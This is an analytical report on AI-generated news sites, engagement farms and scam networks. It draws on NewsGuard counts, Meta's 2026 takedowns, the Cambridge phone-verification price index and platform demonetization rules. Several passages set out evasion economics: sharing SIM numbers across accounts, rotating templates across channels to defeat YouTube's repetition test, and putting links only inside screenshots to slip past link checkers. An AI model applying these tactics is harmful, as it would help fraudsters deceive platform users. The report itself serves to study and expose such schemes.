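NewsGuard's count of these sites has grown steadily. *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) reported 49 in May 2023, and the total reached 277 the next month (Plagiarism Today, *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*, 2026). *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) put it at 1,121 in November 2024. The count was 3,006 by March 2026, and Jordaan reported 3,749 sites in 16 languages that July. By then, Manach's list had nearly 15,000 sites in French alone, plus about 1,500 in English. The totals differ partly because the sources identify machine-written text differently.

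| Source | What it covers | How it identifies machine writing |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2023 | 49 sites in seven languages | Searches for phrases typical of chatbots, then text classification |
| NewsGuard, 2026 | 3,006 sites in 16 languages | Detection software from Pangram Labs, then review by analysts |
| Manach, in Jordaan | About 15,000 sites in French | Output per author, invented journalists, ownership records, shared advertising IDs and style |
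| Nagornov and colleagues | More than 200 AutoBait sites | Prompts and settings left in the sites' code |

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* describes NewsGuard's first method, which was to search for chatbot phrases. This mainly finds careless operators who publish a model's error messages, so a better detector could raise the total even if no new sites appeared. The total also depends on the definition. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, require strong evidence that a site publishes without significant human oversight. NewsGuard's announcement of its new detection system gives the same total of 3,006 but leaves out that condition. The company also said it was finding 300 to 500 new sites a month, but the total rose by only about 185 a month between March and mid-July, though the July figure may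 already have been out of date.

Not all of these sites are after money. NewsGuard linked 358 of the 3,006, or about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

Manach avoids detection software because it produces too many false positives and false negatives. Several of the clues on his list don't depend on wording, so they would still work if a model wrote every article differently. Ad companies use an advertising ID to identify whom to pay, for example, so the same ID on many sites reveals a common owner. This approach requires a lot of judgment, though, and Next's list includes sites that are only partly AI-generated. Manach, who is French, is also more likely to find French sites, so the totals for each language are a poor guide to where the business is largest.

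*Machine-Made Media* (2023) counted articles rather than sites. It used a classifier, a program that sorts texts into human and machine writing, on articles from 3,074 news sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the average share of machine-written articles rose from 0.39% to about 2.2% on misinformation sites and from 0.88% to about 1.4% on mainstream sites. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the January 2022 figures must reflect older text generators or classifier errors, but a constant error rate could not explain the increase. The shares were small because these were mostly ordinary news sites adding some generated articles, which is a different business from running a site that generates nearly everything.

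### Readers from Google

Publishing many articles doesn't guarantee an audience. The Wire by Acutus, a site tied to a public relations firm, published 94 articles supporting the firm's clients and causes, almost all of them generated. Plagiarism Today reports that the site received almost no traffic. The site was promoting a message rather than selling ads, but an ad-funded site with so few readers would have failed too.

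Many successful sites get their readers from Google Discover, a feed that recommends articles to people on their phones without a search. Krug and Manach studied generated sites that had been among the 1,000 sites Discover recommended most. In October 2025 these sites had 15.7 million visitors in France. In 77% of visits, the person had been on Google just before, whether or not they clicked a link there. A high share is expected, because the researchers chose the sites for their success on Discover.

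By April 2026 the monthly audience had reached 23 million, according to *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a release from GESTE, a French association of online publishers. That is a 46% increase in six months, but some of the growth may have come from adding sites recommended by Microsoft's news portal MSN to the newer study.

In October 2025, 87% of the sites had fewer than 250,000 monthly visitors, while the largest publisher reached 7.3 million people across its sites. Manach told Jordaan that two operators had earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site on Discover. Earning that much at one cent a visit would take about 2.2 million visits a day, whereas the whole group of French sites had 1.7 million daily visitors. English-speaking visitors may be worth several times as much to advertisers, which would make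 the claim more plausible, but such a site would still be a rare success.

Manach attributes that site's success to people spending extra time on its deceptive articles to check them and write complaints. In this account, Discover's algorithm treated the extra time as interest and recommended the articles to more people. If this is right, a false story could do better than a dull but accurate one even among readers who didn't believe it.

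### What remains of Facebook's link traffic

The Macedonian sites got their readers from Facebook, which now shows far fewer links. In the third quarter of 2021, 13.5% of posts in American feeds had an outside link, according to Social Media Today. Meta says posts with a link received 1.3% of views in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.1% in the second.

Meta also reports that the 20 most viewed domains made up about 0.3% of all Feed views in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the share stayed at that level in the first half of 2026. This figure understates link traffic because it leaves out smaller domains; all posts with links together received about four times as many views as the top 20 domains. The list is also a poor place to look for farms, since a farm that spreads its links over hundreds of small domains would not appear on it. In early 2026 it consisted of sites such as YouTube, GoFundMe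 and Fox News, and six of the 20 entries were servers that host animated images.

The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) identified a limitation of the ranking. Meta orders domains by how many people saw them at least once, so a site that appears every day in the feeds of a small group can rank below one that a larger group saw a single time.

The figures cover only viewers in the United States, exclude ads, and count views rather than clicks. Meta counts a post as having a link only if the link is in the post itself, which apparently excludes links in comments, where many of the AI image Pages put theirs.

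In French data, GESTE found that Meta's platforms supplied 17% of visits to generated news sites in April 2026, up from 10% in October 2025. Facebook has so many users that even a tiny share of its views can give a website a large audience.

### Efforts to cut off visitors and ads

In March 2024, Google banned what it calls scaled content abuse, the practice of producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. The rule applies to both human and machine writing. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* had already reported Google's statement that it did not focus on whether a person or an AI wrote an article. To enforce the rule, Google has to judge a site's purpose, which is harder than detecting generated text.

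Google said in April 2024 that its latest changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. This is the company's own measurement, and it reflects the combined effect of the new rule and other changes to search. Google Discover seems to have continued recommending generated sites. Manach found that these sites made up almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites Discover recommended most in the summer of 2025.

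*That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites and Turns Them Into AI-Powered* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a September 2026 case involving Brown Brothers Media, which bought declining publications such as Space Daily and VegOut and filled them with AI articles under fake authors' names. Its stories often appeared at the top of Google News's "For You" tab. Google gave the reporters only a general comment and seemed to take no lasting action before they published. Afterwards, Google's treatment of the sites appeared to change, and the company stopped publishing. The timing suggests that publicity prompted these changes, but Google may also have removed many similar sites that no journalist wrote about.

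Brown Brothers Media paid for publications that already had a reputation, just as other farmers pay for aged accounts. AutoBait's operators got reputable sites for less by reusing old domains. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that many of these domains had once held legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse, and that one had belonged to a financial blogger who died. If a farm needs an established domain for each new site, replacing a lost site costs more than generating articles.

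Advertisers can reduce a site's income by refusing to bid on its ad space. They mainly refuse to bid on "made-for-advertising" sites, which exist to show as many ads as possible and often buy visitors for less than the ads earn. Adalytics cites a 2023 study by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade group, which found that such sites received 21% of ad impressions. In response, advertisers began to exclude these sites, but Adalytics still found examples of ads from the association's members on them in 2024. It did not measure how far the 21% share had fallen.

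NewsGuard now supplies its list of generated sites to ad-buying systems so advertisers can avoid those sites before bidding. DoubleVerify offers a similar filter. Because both companies sell these services, they benefit when the problem looks large, which is a reason to be cautious about their estimates of its size.

Exclusion should do the most harm to farms that buy traffic. If it cut the example site's income from one cent to half a cent per visit, the $2.24 slideshow would need 448 free visits to break even instead of 224. An operator paying 0.8 cents per visit would lose money on every visit.

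## The account networks Meta removed in 2026

Advertisers can stop paying a website, but they have no control over a farm that takes money directly from its victims. Such a farm depends on its accounts, which the platform can remove. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes three networks with about 1.08 million accounts and Pages between them. One posted engagement bait to find people for a gift-card scam. Another was a stock of mostly unused accounts from Pakistan. The third, a much smaller network in Uganda, collected donations for fake charities. Meta mentions AI only in the gift-card case.

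### Bait for a gift-card scam

The gift-card network had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages and mainly targeted Americans. Its operators posted in large public Facebook Groups, which gave them an audience without having to build a following. They used AI-generated images, celebrities and emotional posts about religion or politics to attract clicks and comments. They then targeted people who responded with the giveaway scam described earlier, telling them to buy gift cards to claim a prize. A victim can pay by sending the card's code in a message, so the scammer doesn't need a bank account that will accept the money. This avoids part of the payment bottleneck, though the scammer still has to spend or resell the card.

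The captions contained coded strings, which Meta believes were tracking markers that helped the operators coordinate automatically generated posts, much as advertisers use codes to learn which version of an ad brought in a customer. Scammers need such codes more than engagement farmers who live on creator payouts. A farmer can judge a picture by its views, but a scammer's most viewed picture may attract people who would never pay a fee. If a code followed a victim from the post to the payment, the scammer could see which pictures were worth making again.

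These codes also let investigators connect the posts, and would have done so even if a language model had worded every caption differently. But the operators could drop the visible codes without losing much if they kept a private record of which account posted which picture.

The network's devices were harder to disguise. A few of them controlled a disproportionate number of accounts, which supposedly belonged to people in many countries. Giving each account its own phone would have cost far more than registering the account. Operators can imitate separate devices with software, but then they have to make half a million imitations look unrelated.

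Meta doesn't report the network's income or lifespan, how many people saw the bait, answered it or paid, how many of the 500,000 were Pages, or whether people or software wrote the messages to victims. The company also removed a second large network but doesn't give its size. That network used AI-generated religious images to find people and apparently asked them for "donations" elsewhere.

By a rough calculation, the scam needed few victims to cover the cost of verifying its accounts. At eight cents per phone verification, the average price for Meta in the Cambridge data below, verifying 500,000 accounts would cost $40,000. If each victim paid $100, the invented fee used earlier, 400 victims would cover that cost, or one for every 1,250 accounts. Devices and labor would raise the number of victims needed. Most of the accounts could still have produced none, so the number of accounts removed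 is a poor guide to how many people were scammed.

### Accounts made in bulk and stored

The Pakistani network had more than 575,000 Facebook accounts. Its operators used scripts to register them in bursts, then left most of them dormant. That is a small number for Facebook, which was removing about half a million fake accounts an hour in late 2025. The Pakistani accounts are notable because they had passed registration and were getting older.

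In the cheap-content example of the profit model, a farmer could pay up to $1.90 more for an aged account for each day it outlasted a new one. The maker may spend less than that. If verification costs eight cents per account and only one account in ten survives long enough to sell (an invented share), the maker spends 80 cents on verification for each account sold. Warehousing can therefore be profitable even if Facebook finds most of the stock. It isn't profitable if aged accounts last no longer than new ones, and Meta publishes no figures on the difference.

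Investigators had almost no posts to examine, so they looked at the accounts' names. A program had apparently generated them in Hindi without following Hindi spelling. One name that Meta cites repeats one consonant three times and then another three times, which Meta compares to calling someone "SSSSS KKKKK." Meta contrasts it with Ujjwal Kashyap, a real name whose spelling joins consonants in ways that the program's output did not.

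The operators could easily correct this mistake with a list of common Hindi names, which a language model could supply at almost no cost. Searching for impossible names, like searching for chatbot phrases on generated websites, finds careless operators. Meta also used other signs from the time of registration, which may be harder to fake, but it does not identify them, and publishing them would help future operators.

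Elsewhere in the chapter, Meta argues that scammers still struggle to expand their online infrastructure because established platforms have long experience in detecting scripts. But the Pakistani operators scripted more than half a million accounts. Whether the case supports Meta's argument depends on how long the accounts had been dormant, which Meta doesn't disclose. They would have gained almost no age in a few days, but many would have been ready to sell after a year. Meta says it exposed the operation before the accounts could engage with anyone. However, any accounts already sold would no longer have been dormant, so investigators looking for unused accounts could have missed them.

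### The market price of a verification

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone and require the user to enter it. Sellers with banks of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers receive these codes for customers, who can then register accounts without a phone for each one. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, used the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) to study this market. The index tracks daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

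COTSI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers built the index. They identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the ten largest. From these they chose sellers that openly published both prices and stock and whose verifications were of comparable quality. A script collects the price and the number of verifications available for each combination of country and platform. The average price is

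P = Σpᵢsᵢ / Σsᵢ

where pᵢ is the price of an offer and sᵢ is the number of verifications available at that price. If one seller has 900 codes at 5 cents and another has 100 at 55 cents, the index shows 10 cents, although a simple average of the two prices would be 30 cents. The weights reflect what is in stock rather than what customers bought. If experienced buyers prefer the expensive codes because they work more often, the index understates what those buyers pay.

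The University of Cambridge published these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Verification | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japanese number, any platform | $4.93 |
| Australian number, any platform | $3.24 |
| American number, any platform | $0.26 |
| British number, any platform | $0.10 |
| Russian number, any platform | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, any country | $1.02 |
| Telegram, any country | $0.89 |
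| TikTok or LinkedIn, any country | $0.11 |
| X or Instagram, any country | $0.10 |
| Meta, any country | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. SIM costs can't explain why prices differ between platforms, because a seller can use the same card for hundreds of them. According to The Jerusalem Post, an American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but eight cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, suggested that messaging apps may vet new accounts more strictly and called X "quite lax" by comparison.

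Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers think people running political campaigns were buying local numbers, because users of these apps can see which country a number comes from. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post to another without most users noticing.

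This limits what one country can achieve by regulating SIM cards. A farmer who wants to reach Japanese users on Facebook can buy whichever country's number is cheapest instead of a Japanese one, which costs $4.93. In April 2025, Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. The law may raise the price of British numbers, but Facebook farms that target British users, like the ones in Sri Lanka and Pakistan, can register their accounts with numbers from other countries.

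A cheap code may also be a bad bargain if it is likely to fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms can often recognize and block virtual numbers, while a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's. At eight cents a code with no refunds for failures, an account costs about 38 cents at the lower success rate and 9 cents at the higher one.

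A farmer can lower the cost per account by using one phone number for several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) illustrates this with older published prices for Google accounts. A single-use code cost 14 cents, while a SIM card bought in bulk cost 14 to 42 cents and could serve at least five accounts, or about 3 to 8 cents per account. But a shared number also links the accounts, so a platform that finds one can look for the rest.

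The Cambridge figures may already be out of date. SMS-Activate, one of the four sellers in the study, closed in December 2025, according to Doğan's *I Tested 8 SMS Verification Services After SMS-Activate Shut Down*. Its buyers may have moved to sellers with different prices.

### Who makes accounts and who uses them

Sellers of established accounts ask far more than the price of a code. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined about 38,000 accounts for sale and found median asking prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 listings on a single marketplace, Fameswap, with a combined asking price of $366.7 million and more than 2.6 billion claimed followers. The average asking price was about $14,400 per account, but that includes 16 listings above $1 million. Buyers paid much less, an average of about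 $730 in the 1,590 transactions that disclosed a price.

Buyers on Fameswap mostly pay for an account's audience. The Pakistani accounts had almost none, so their makers could offer only the accounts' age and completed registration. The accounts would presumably have sold for a small fraction of these prices, but a maker with half a million of them doesn't need much for each one.

Meta thinks scam operations increasingly resemble supply chains, in which one group creates accounts and another deploys them. This split makes sense because the jobs require different skills. An account maker has to obtain phone numbers, write registration scripts and get past the platform's checks, while a scammer needs convincing bait, a story for the victim and a way to collect the money. A maker who sells to several scammers can also spread the cost of the scripts over more accounts and get paid even if a customer's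 scam fails.

However, the Pakistani case is only weak evidence that this happens. A scammer who expected to lose accounts would also keep spares, which would look the same as stock for sale. A sale would be easier to recognize afterwards, because the buyer would use the accounts from different devices, perhaps in another country, but Meta reports no such change.

If the people who make fake accounts are separate from those who use them, removing one maker's stock can disrupt many scams at once. Meta adds that every handoff gives defenders another chance to intervene. But the buyers can go to another seller, and a platform that removes accounts before they are sold doesn't learn who would have bought them.

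When farms buy accounts from separate makers, it is also harder to tell which farms are working together. Two unconnected farms may buy from the same maker and end up with accounts that have similar names and registration dates. An investigator who groups accounts by those features would mistake the maker's customers for a single network. The 575,000 Pakistani accounts could have come from several operators who used the same script.

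### Fake charities in Uganda

The Ugandan network had 5,000 Instagram accounts, making it about a hundredth the size of the others. The accounts impersonated charities and animal-rescue groups and appealed to people in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and the European Union. Phone verification for all of them would have cost about $500, at ten cents per account.

Meta doesn't describe any automation in this case. The operators posted distressing videos that spread without much help, so they didn't have to follow or message potential donors. Each profile had a single link to an outside site where people could pay. This left investigators few connections between accounts to examine and no suspicious links in the posts. Donors also expected nothing in return, so many never realized they had been cheated and had no reason to file a report.

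The BBC investigated this trade in the Ugandan town of Mityana. Its undercover reporters found that the owners of sham dog shelters charged content creators to film their animals. Each creator then posted the videos and raised money separately. One injured dog, named Russet by a British social media user, appeared in hundreds of fundraising campaigns from at least a dozen accounts within three weeks. Shelter owner Charles Lubajja told the reporters that some creators had deliberately cut dogs when they ran out of material.

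The shelter supplies footage to these creators, much as account makers supply accounts to buyers. Farmers elsewhere use an image generator instead. Generated videos could replace footage of real dogs, but neither Meta's description nor the BBC's article mentions such videos. At the list price given earlier, a ten-second clip would cost a dollar, and creators who can reuse footage of the same dog have little need for new clips.

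The shelters also complicate Meta's evidence of coordination. Meta says the operators ran parallel campaigns for the same invented causes, sometimes with the same animals or footage. One would expect shared footage from a coordinated group, but also from competitors who had rented the same dogs. Meta doesn't say what first exposed the accounts, so it may have had other evidence connecting them. It later set up detection that looks for a combination of donation requests, links to outside payment services and signs of abusive coordination. A genuine shelter would meet the first two criteria, so avoiding false positives depends largely on how well Meta can judge the third.

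Meta doesn't say how much the network earned, but the BBC's reporting gives some idea of the scale. Hundreds of GoFundMe campaigns for animal shelters in Uganda raised more than $730,000 over five years. That is about $146,000 a year, or roughly what eight Pages like Britain Today would earn. The total may include honest shelters, and it leaves out donations through PayPal and other services, so the scams could have earned less or considerably more. Nearly 40% of the campaigns had links to Mityana. Pulse Uganda (2026) reported this as up to 40% of the money, but campaigns vary too much in size to infer a share of the money from a share of the campaigns.

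Some of the pressure on these scammers has come from former donors. Lubajja told the undercover reporters that the scammers' "biggest problem" was We Won't Be Scammed, a campaign that a woman in Yorkshire started after sending money to a man in Mityana. Its members publicize the accounts they consider the worst. Such warnings can reduce the income of every account that uses the same appeal, whereas a scammer who loses one Instagram account can register another for ten cents. Meta describes the network as part of a persistent group of repeat offenders.

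### Spam replies on Threads

In July 2026, Engadget's *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* described a network still operating on Threads, another Meta platform. Its accounts replied to popular posts with a meaningless phrase, such as "pencil shavings curl like thoughts," and a blurry screenshot of a fake newspaper story. The story claimed that the YouTuber Mr Beast was giving away money on a website. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, connected the accounts to more than 10,000 sites that posed as cryptocurrency casinos.

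The sites offered visitors free credit and told them they had won. The reporter received $3,000 in supposed winnings and could withdraw them only by entering a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address. Edwards said such sites typically then show false returns and encourage people to deposit more of their own money.

The replies showed the site's address only inside the screenshot, where automated link checkers might miss it. Edwards thought the operators were also testing different versions to see which got the most views. Posting replies suited Threads, where replies account for half of all views. The odd phrases and blurry pictures may have helped too, since people who stop to work out what they are looking at spend longer on the post. Engadget doesn't say whether a language model wrote the phrases. Varying them would have defeated a search for identical text, but not a search for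 the same fake newspaper page.

Engadget reported view counts and how long the scam had been running, which Meta leaves out for its own cases. A handful of the accounts received nearly a million views in 30 days, and the fake newspaper screenshots had been appearing for more than a year. One victim who deposited $120 would bring in as much as creator payouts on all those views. Many of the casino sites had very little traffic, and nobody knows how many people paid. Edwards was confident that the operators were spending significant amounts on ads, which would make little sense if the scam earned nothing.

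The network lasted for over a year, but its accounts may not have. Meta seemed to be removing some of them, and the operators used relatively new accounts alongside hacked ones that had belonged to ordinary users. A hacked account already has a history, so it can do the same job as a warehoused one without the wait. An operator with a steady supply of either can stay in business even if T, the average survival time of an account, is short.

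The operators may have been active elsewhere for just as long. In July 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) described more than 1,200 scam gambling sites whose promoters used Mr Beast's name on Discord and other platforms. Engadget found that some of the domains on Threads had also appeared in a wave of Discord spam that year. The shared domains suggest a connection, though two groups could have used the same supplier.

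Meta's fraud chapter doesn't mention the Mr Beast network, and the company didn't comment before Engadget published its article. Meta may have been investigating and left the accounts up to avoid alerting the people who run them. Still, the case raises doubts about Meta's argument that behavior exposes networks even when their posts look ordinary, because these posts were so recognizable that they had become a running joke among Threads users. Mark Beare of Malwarebytes, which sells protection against scams, said that Meta had the technology to stop them but had not made it a priority. Beare has no inside knowledge of Meta's priorities, but the repeated screenshots make sophisticated disguise an unlikely explanation for the delay.

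Engadget could see only accounts still up, and Meta's report covers only those it took down, so neither source can show what share of scam accounts Meta removes. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* comes closer, because its researchers identified fraudulent accounts themselves, then checked what had happened to them, and found that the platforms had acted against only 19.7%. That figure covers several platforms and predates the 2026 takedowns, and the accounts had all been advertised for sale in places where the platforms could also have looked.

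## Cutting off payments to engagement farms

Facebook, X and YouTube can demonetize an engagement farm, which means excluding it from creator payouts, without deleting its accounts. If the farm has no other income, this ends an account's useful life just as deletion would, and so shortens T in the profit model. A farm that uses its posts to find scam victims or sell courses loses much less.

A platform can also keep money that an account has already earned. YouTube may withhold earnings connected with a violation, or deduct them from an unpaid balance or later payments. Suppose the example account with cheap content earns its $40 over 20 days, and the platform catches it before paying. The farmer loses the $5 spent on the account and the $2 spent on content, a total of $7. If the platform had paid before deleting the account, the farmer would have made a profit of $33.

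### Copied posts on Facebook and X

Meta tightened Facebook's payout rules twice in 2025. In April it said it would end monetization for networks of accounts that share the same spammy content and for accounts whose captions have nothing to do with their pictures. Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025) gives the example of a cute dog with a caption about airplane facts. Engadget's *Meta finally acknowledges that Facebook has a major spam problem* noted that Meta did not mention AI-generated spam.

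The second change, in July, concerned unoriginal content. Under the rules in Meta's *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025), an account that repeatedly reuses other people's videos, photos or text without permission or meaningful changes loses monetization for a time, and Facebook shows all of the account's posts to fewer people. When Facebook's systems find duplicate videos, they reduce the reach of the copies.

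Meta announced at the same time that it had acted on around 500,000 accounts for spammy behavior or fake engagement in the first half of 2025. Some lost monetization, while others only had their comments demoted or the reach of their posts reduced. Meta doesn't say how many accounts received each penalty. The July rules began after this period, so the figure doesn't measure their effect. EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that Facebook paid about 16.2 million accounts in 2025. Even if all 500,000 were among those paid, they would make up only about 3% of the total.

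Meta also removed more than 20 million accounts in 2025 for impersonating large creators, down from more than 23 million in 2024. About 10 million of the 2025 removals came in the first half of the year, so the pace hardly changed after July. According to Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026), reports of impersonation involving large creators fell by 33%. The drop in reports is better evidence of progress than the removals, because users should report less when they see fewer fakes. But they may also report less if they think reporting is useless, and Meta doesn't give the number of reports. Neither figure covers a farm that invents its own name, as Britain Today did.

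In March 2026, Meta defined original content as anything "filmed or produced directly by a creator" or by the owner of the profile or Page. A reel that uses someone else's material can also qualify if a creator appears on screen and adds something new, such as analysis. Adding a border or captions or changing the speed isn't enough. Accounts that keep posting mainly unoriginal content may lose recommendations and payouts.

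Meta also reported that views of original reels, and the time people spent watching them, about doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. It did not publish the same figures for unoriginal reels. Original reels may have gained at the expense of copies, or people may have watched more reels of every kind.

X went further with a rule that redirects revenue from a copied post to its original author. In July 2026 it removed nearly 4,000 accounts from revenue sharing and said 1.5 million posts were stolen. If all of those posts came from the removed accounts, which is uncertain, the accounts averaged at least 375 copied posts each. Redirecting the revenue removes the copier's gain even when the account stays in the program, and it gives authors a reason to report copies.

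### Why generated posts pass a test for copying

A copy-detection system compares a new post with earlier ones and flags close matches. A newly generated picture usually has no earlier post to match. A farm may make a thousand pictures of wood carvings from nearly the same prompt, but it is still the first to post each one.

Read literally, Meta's definition makes such a picture original, because the Page's owner produced it. Meta could answer that typing a prompt isn't producing something directly, but its guidelines don't mention AI. Meta's *Supporting Creators Who Post Original Content on Facebook* (2026), the version for creators, doesn't mention it either. Some of the doubling in views of original reels could therefore come from AI-generated ones.

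X's rule has a similar weakness. When a farm generates a picture and another account copies it, the farm is the original author, so the rule would presumably send the copier's revenue to the farm. X separately restricts payouts for AI-generated deepfakes, according to *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026). Deepfakes are realistic imitations of real people or events, so that restriction wouldn't cover a picture of an invented log cabin.

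Rules against copying may push farms toward image generators. At the list price of 1.7 cents per image, the example account would spend 34 cents a day on 20 new pictures, or 17% of its $2 daily income. A copying farm that lost more than 17% of its income to the rules would earn more by generating its pictures, assuming they draw as many views as stolen ones.

Rewritten posts are harder to classify. Meta counts a post with minor edits to someone else's work as unoriginal, but a language model can change every sentence of a text while keeping its content. A reviewer who saw both versions might recognize the copy, but an automated search for close matches might never match them.

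### YouTube's test for repetition

YouTube also has a rule against reused content, but it compares a channel's videos with one another as well. On July 15, 2025, it renamed its policy on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and clarified that it includes mass-produced material. YouTube called the update minor because such material had never been eligible for payouts. The policy covered videos made from a template with little variation, and content that is "easily replicable at scale." It could apply to the farm with a thousand wood carvings even though none of them copies another creator's work. YouTube can remove monetization from the entire channel for a violation.

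In July 2026, YouTube divided the content covered by the policy into three categories: generic or repetitive content, unsatisfying or off-putting content, and AI personas that discuss sensitive topics. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) describes this as clearer guidance with no change in the rules. Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* reports that Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, also said he was not announcing a new policy.

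YouTube's wording shifted from how someone makes a video to how viewers experience it. It now describes repetitive content as videos that may feel repetitive to someone who watches several in a row from the same channel. Its examples of off-putting content include series about animals "in exaggerated distress or peril," which would fit FutureRiderUS's clips of animals fleeing the Los Angeles fires if the account had posted them on YouTube. The AI persona category covers cases such as an artificial "doctor" who recommends remedies. Creators can still earn money from AI-generated videos that express an original idea, such as a character and story they invented.

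These rules require human judgment, and YouTube receives more than 20 million uploads a day, according to Tubefilter. YouTube says its reviewers can't check every video on a channel, so they may focus on its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those with the most watch time.

A farm can also make each channel look more varied by spreading its templates across several channels. Suppose it has ten channels and rotates ten templates so that each channel repeats a template only once every ten videos. The farm's total output is just as repetitive, but someone who watches three videos in a row on one channel sees three different formats. YouTube prohibits creators from using other channels to get around a suspension, but to enforce this it must first work out which channels the same farm runs.

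In December 2026, YouTube began excluding fully AI-generated music tracks from payouts funded by subscriptions, according to *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026). Part of YouTube's payout system therefore depends on how a track was made, whereas the rewards described earlier did not depend on how content was made.

| Test | What the platform has to establish | Can new, mass-produced AI content pass? |
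|---|---|---|
| Copying (Facebook and X) | Someone else posted it first | Yes, unless it closely resembles an earlier post |
| Repetition (YouTube) | A channel's videos are too similar | Yes, if the channel varies them enough |
| Origin (YouTube's music subscriptions) | AI made the entire track | Yes, if a person contributes part of it or the platform fails to recognize it as AI |

The origin test closes the gap in the rules against copying, but it also excludes carefully made AI tracks that people enjoy. Hutchinson expects questions about where YouTube will draw the line on partial AI use, and a farm could try to qualify by adding a few seconds of human singing to an AI track.

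### Channels that disappeared from YouTube

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named fighting low-quality AI content as a top priority for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). Around the same time, the video-editing company Kapwing found that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels had disappeared or lost all their videos. Those 16 channels together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Kapwing estimated that they earned about $9.8 million a year, using the midpoints of ranges from the statistics site Social Blade, according to Net Influencer.

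In an earlier survey, Kapwing examined 15,000 of the most popular channels and found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos, according to *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026). Together these 278 channels had more than 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year. If the 16 missing channels were all in this group, they accounted for about 7% of its views and 8% of its income. That is a substantial loss for their owners, but it leaves most of the group's income in place.

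YouTube did not remove all 16 channels, and its payout rule seems to have played little part. YouTube spokesperson Boot Bullwinkle told reporters that the company had used its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams to remove 11 of the channels Kapwing flagged, according to the news site techyes. It had suspended one from its payout program, and the owners of the rest had renamed them, deleted them or made them private. YouTube did act against large AI channels, but only the suspension was clearly a case of cutting off payments.

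Other channels stayed up. That January, Tubefilter (2026) cited a Kapwing report that at least 18 AI slop channels had been deleted or emptied, but described the genre as still prevalent on YouTube. In March, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) described a network that used artificial news anchors and AI-written scripts to attract people interested in the war in Ukraine. The network was active in January 2026, six months after the inauthentic content rule took effect. Many of its views may predate the rule, though, and a view count doesn't show whether YouTube paid the channels.

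Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, provides more direct evidence of continuing income. It found that top AI slop channels for children earned more than $4.25 million a year. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a letter to YouTube arguing that no policy would be sufficient until the company removed the financial incentive. Demonetization is supposed to remove that incentive, so the complaint is partly about enforcement.

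### Demonetized accounts that earned again

In June 2026, Euronews reported that Facebook pages with repeated violations had continued to earn money. *Banned but still paid*, by Desmarais, describes a study by the nonprofit What to Fix and the Bosnian fact-checking organization Raskrinkavanje. The "ban" in the headline was a loss of monetization, and the pages could remain on Facebook.

What to Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) examines 290 pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. It compares the dates of these checks with an archive of Meta's public lists of the publishers it pays, and reports that 51 of the pages, or 18%, had belonged to at least one payout program. Meta had invited nine of them to join its newer Content Monetization program, including the page with the most fact-checks, 464.

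Of the pages that lost monetization, 84% later regained it. More than half of the restrictions lasted less than a month, and some lasted only two days. In the profit model's example, a farmer whose account makes $1.90 a day after content costs would lose $3.80 in a two-day suspension and $57 in a month. Buying a $5 replacement account would therefore make sense only for the month-long suspension, and only if the new account could join the payout program quickly.

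The 84% comes from a small group of at most 51 pages that lost monetization. Regaining it doesn't always mean that enforcement failed, because Meta's rules allow temporary penalties, and a page may have corrected its false posts or won an appeal. But What to Fix found that Meta had reinstated several pages even though Raskrinkavanje had not formally lifted its ratings. Meta may have let some ratings expire or removed them itself, but it did not respond to the researchers' questions.

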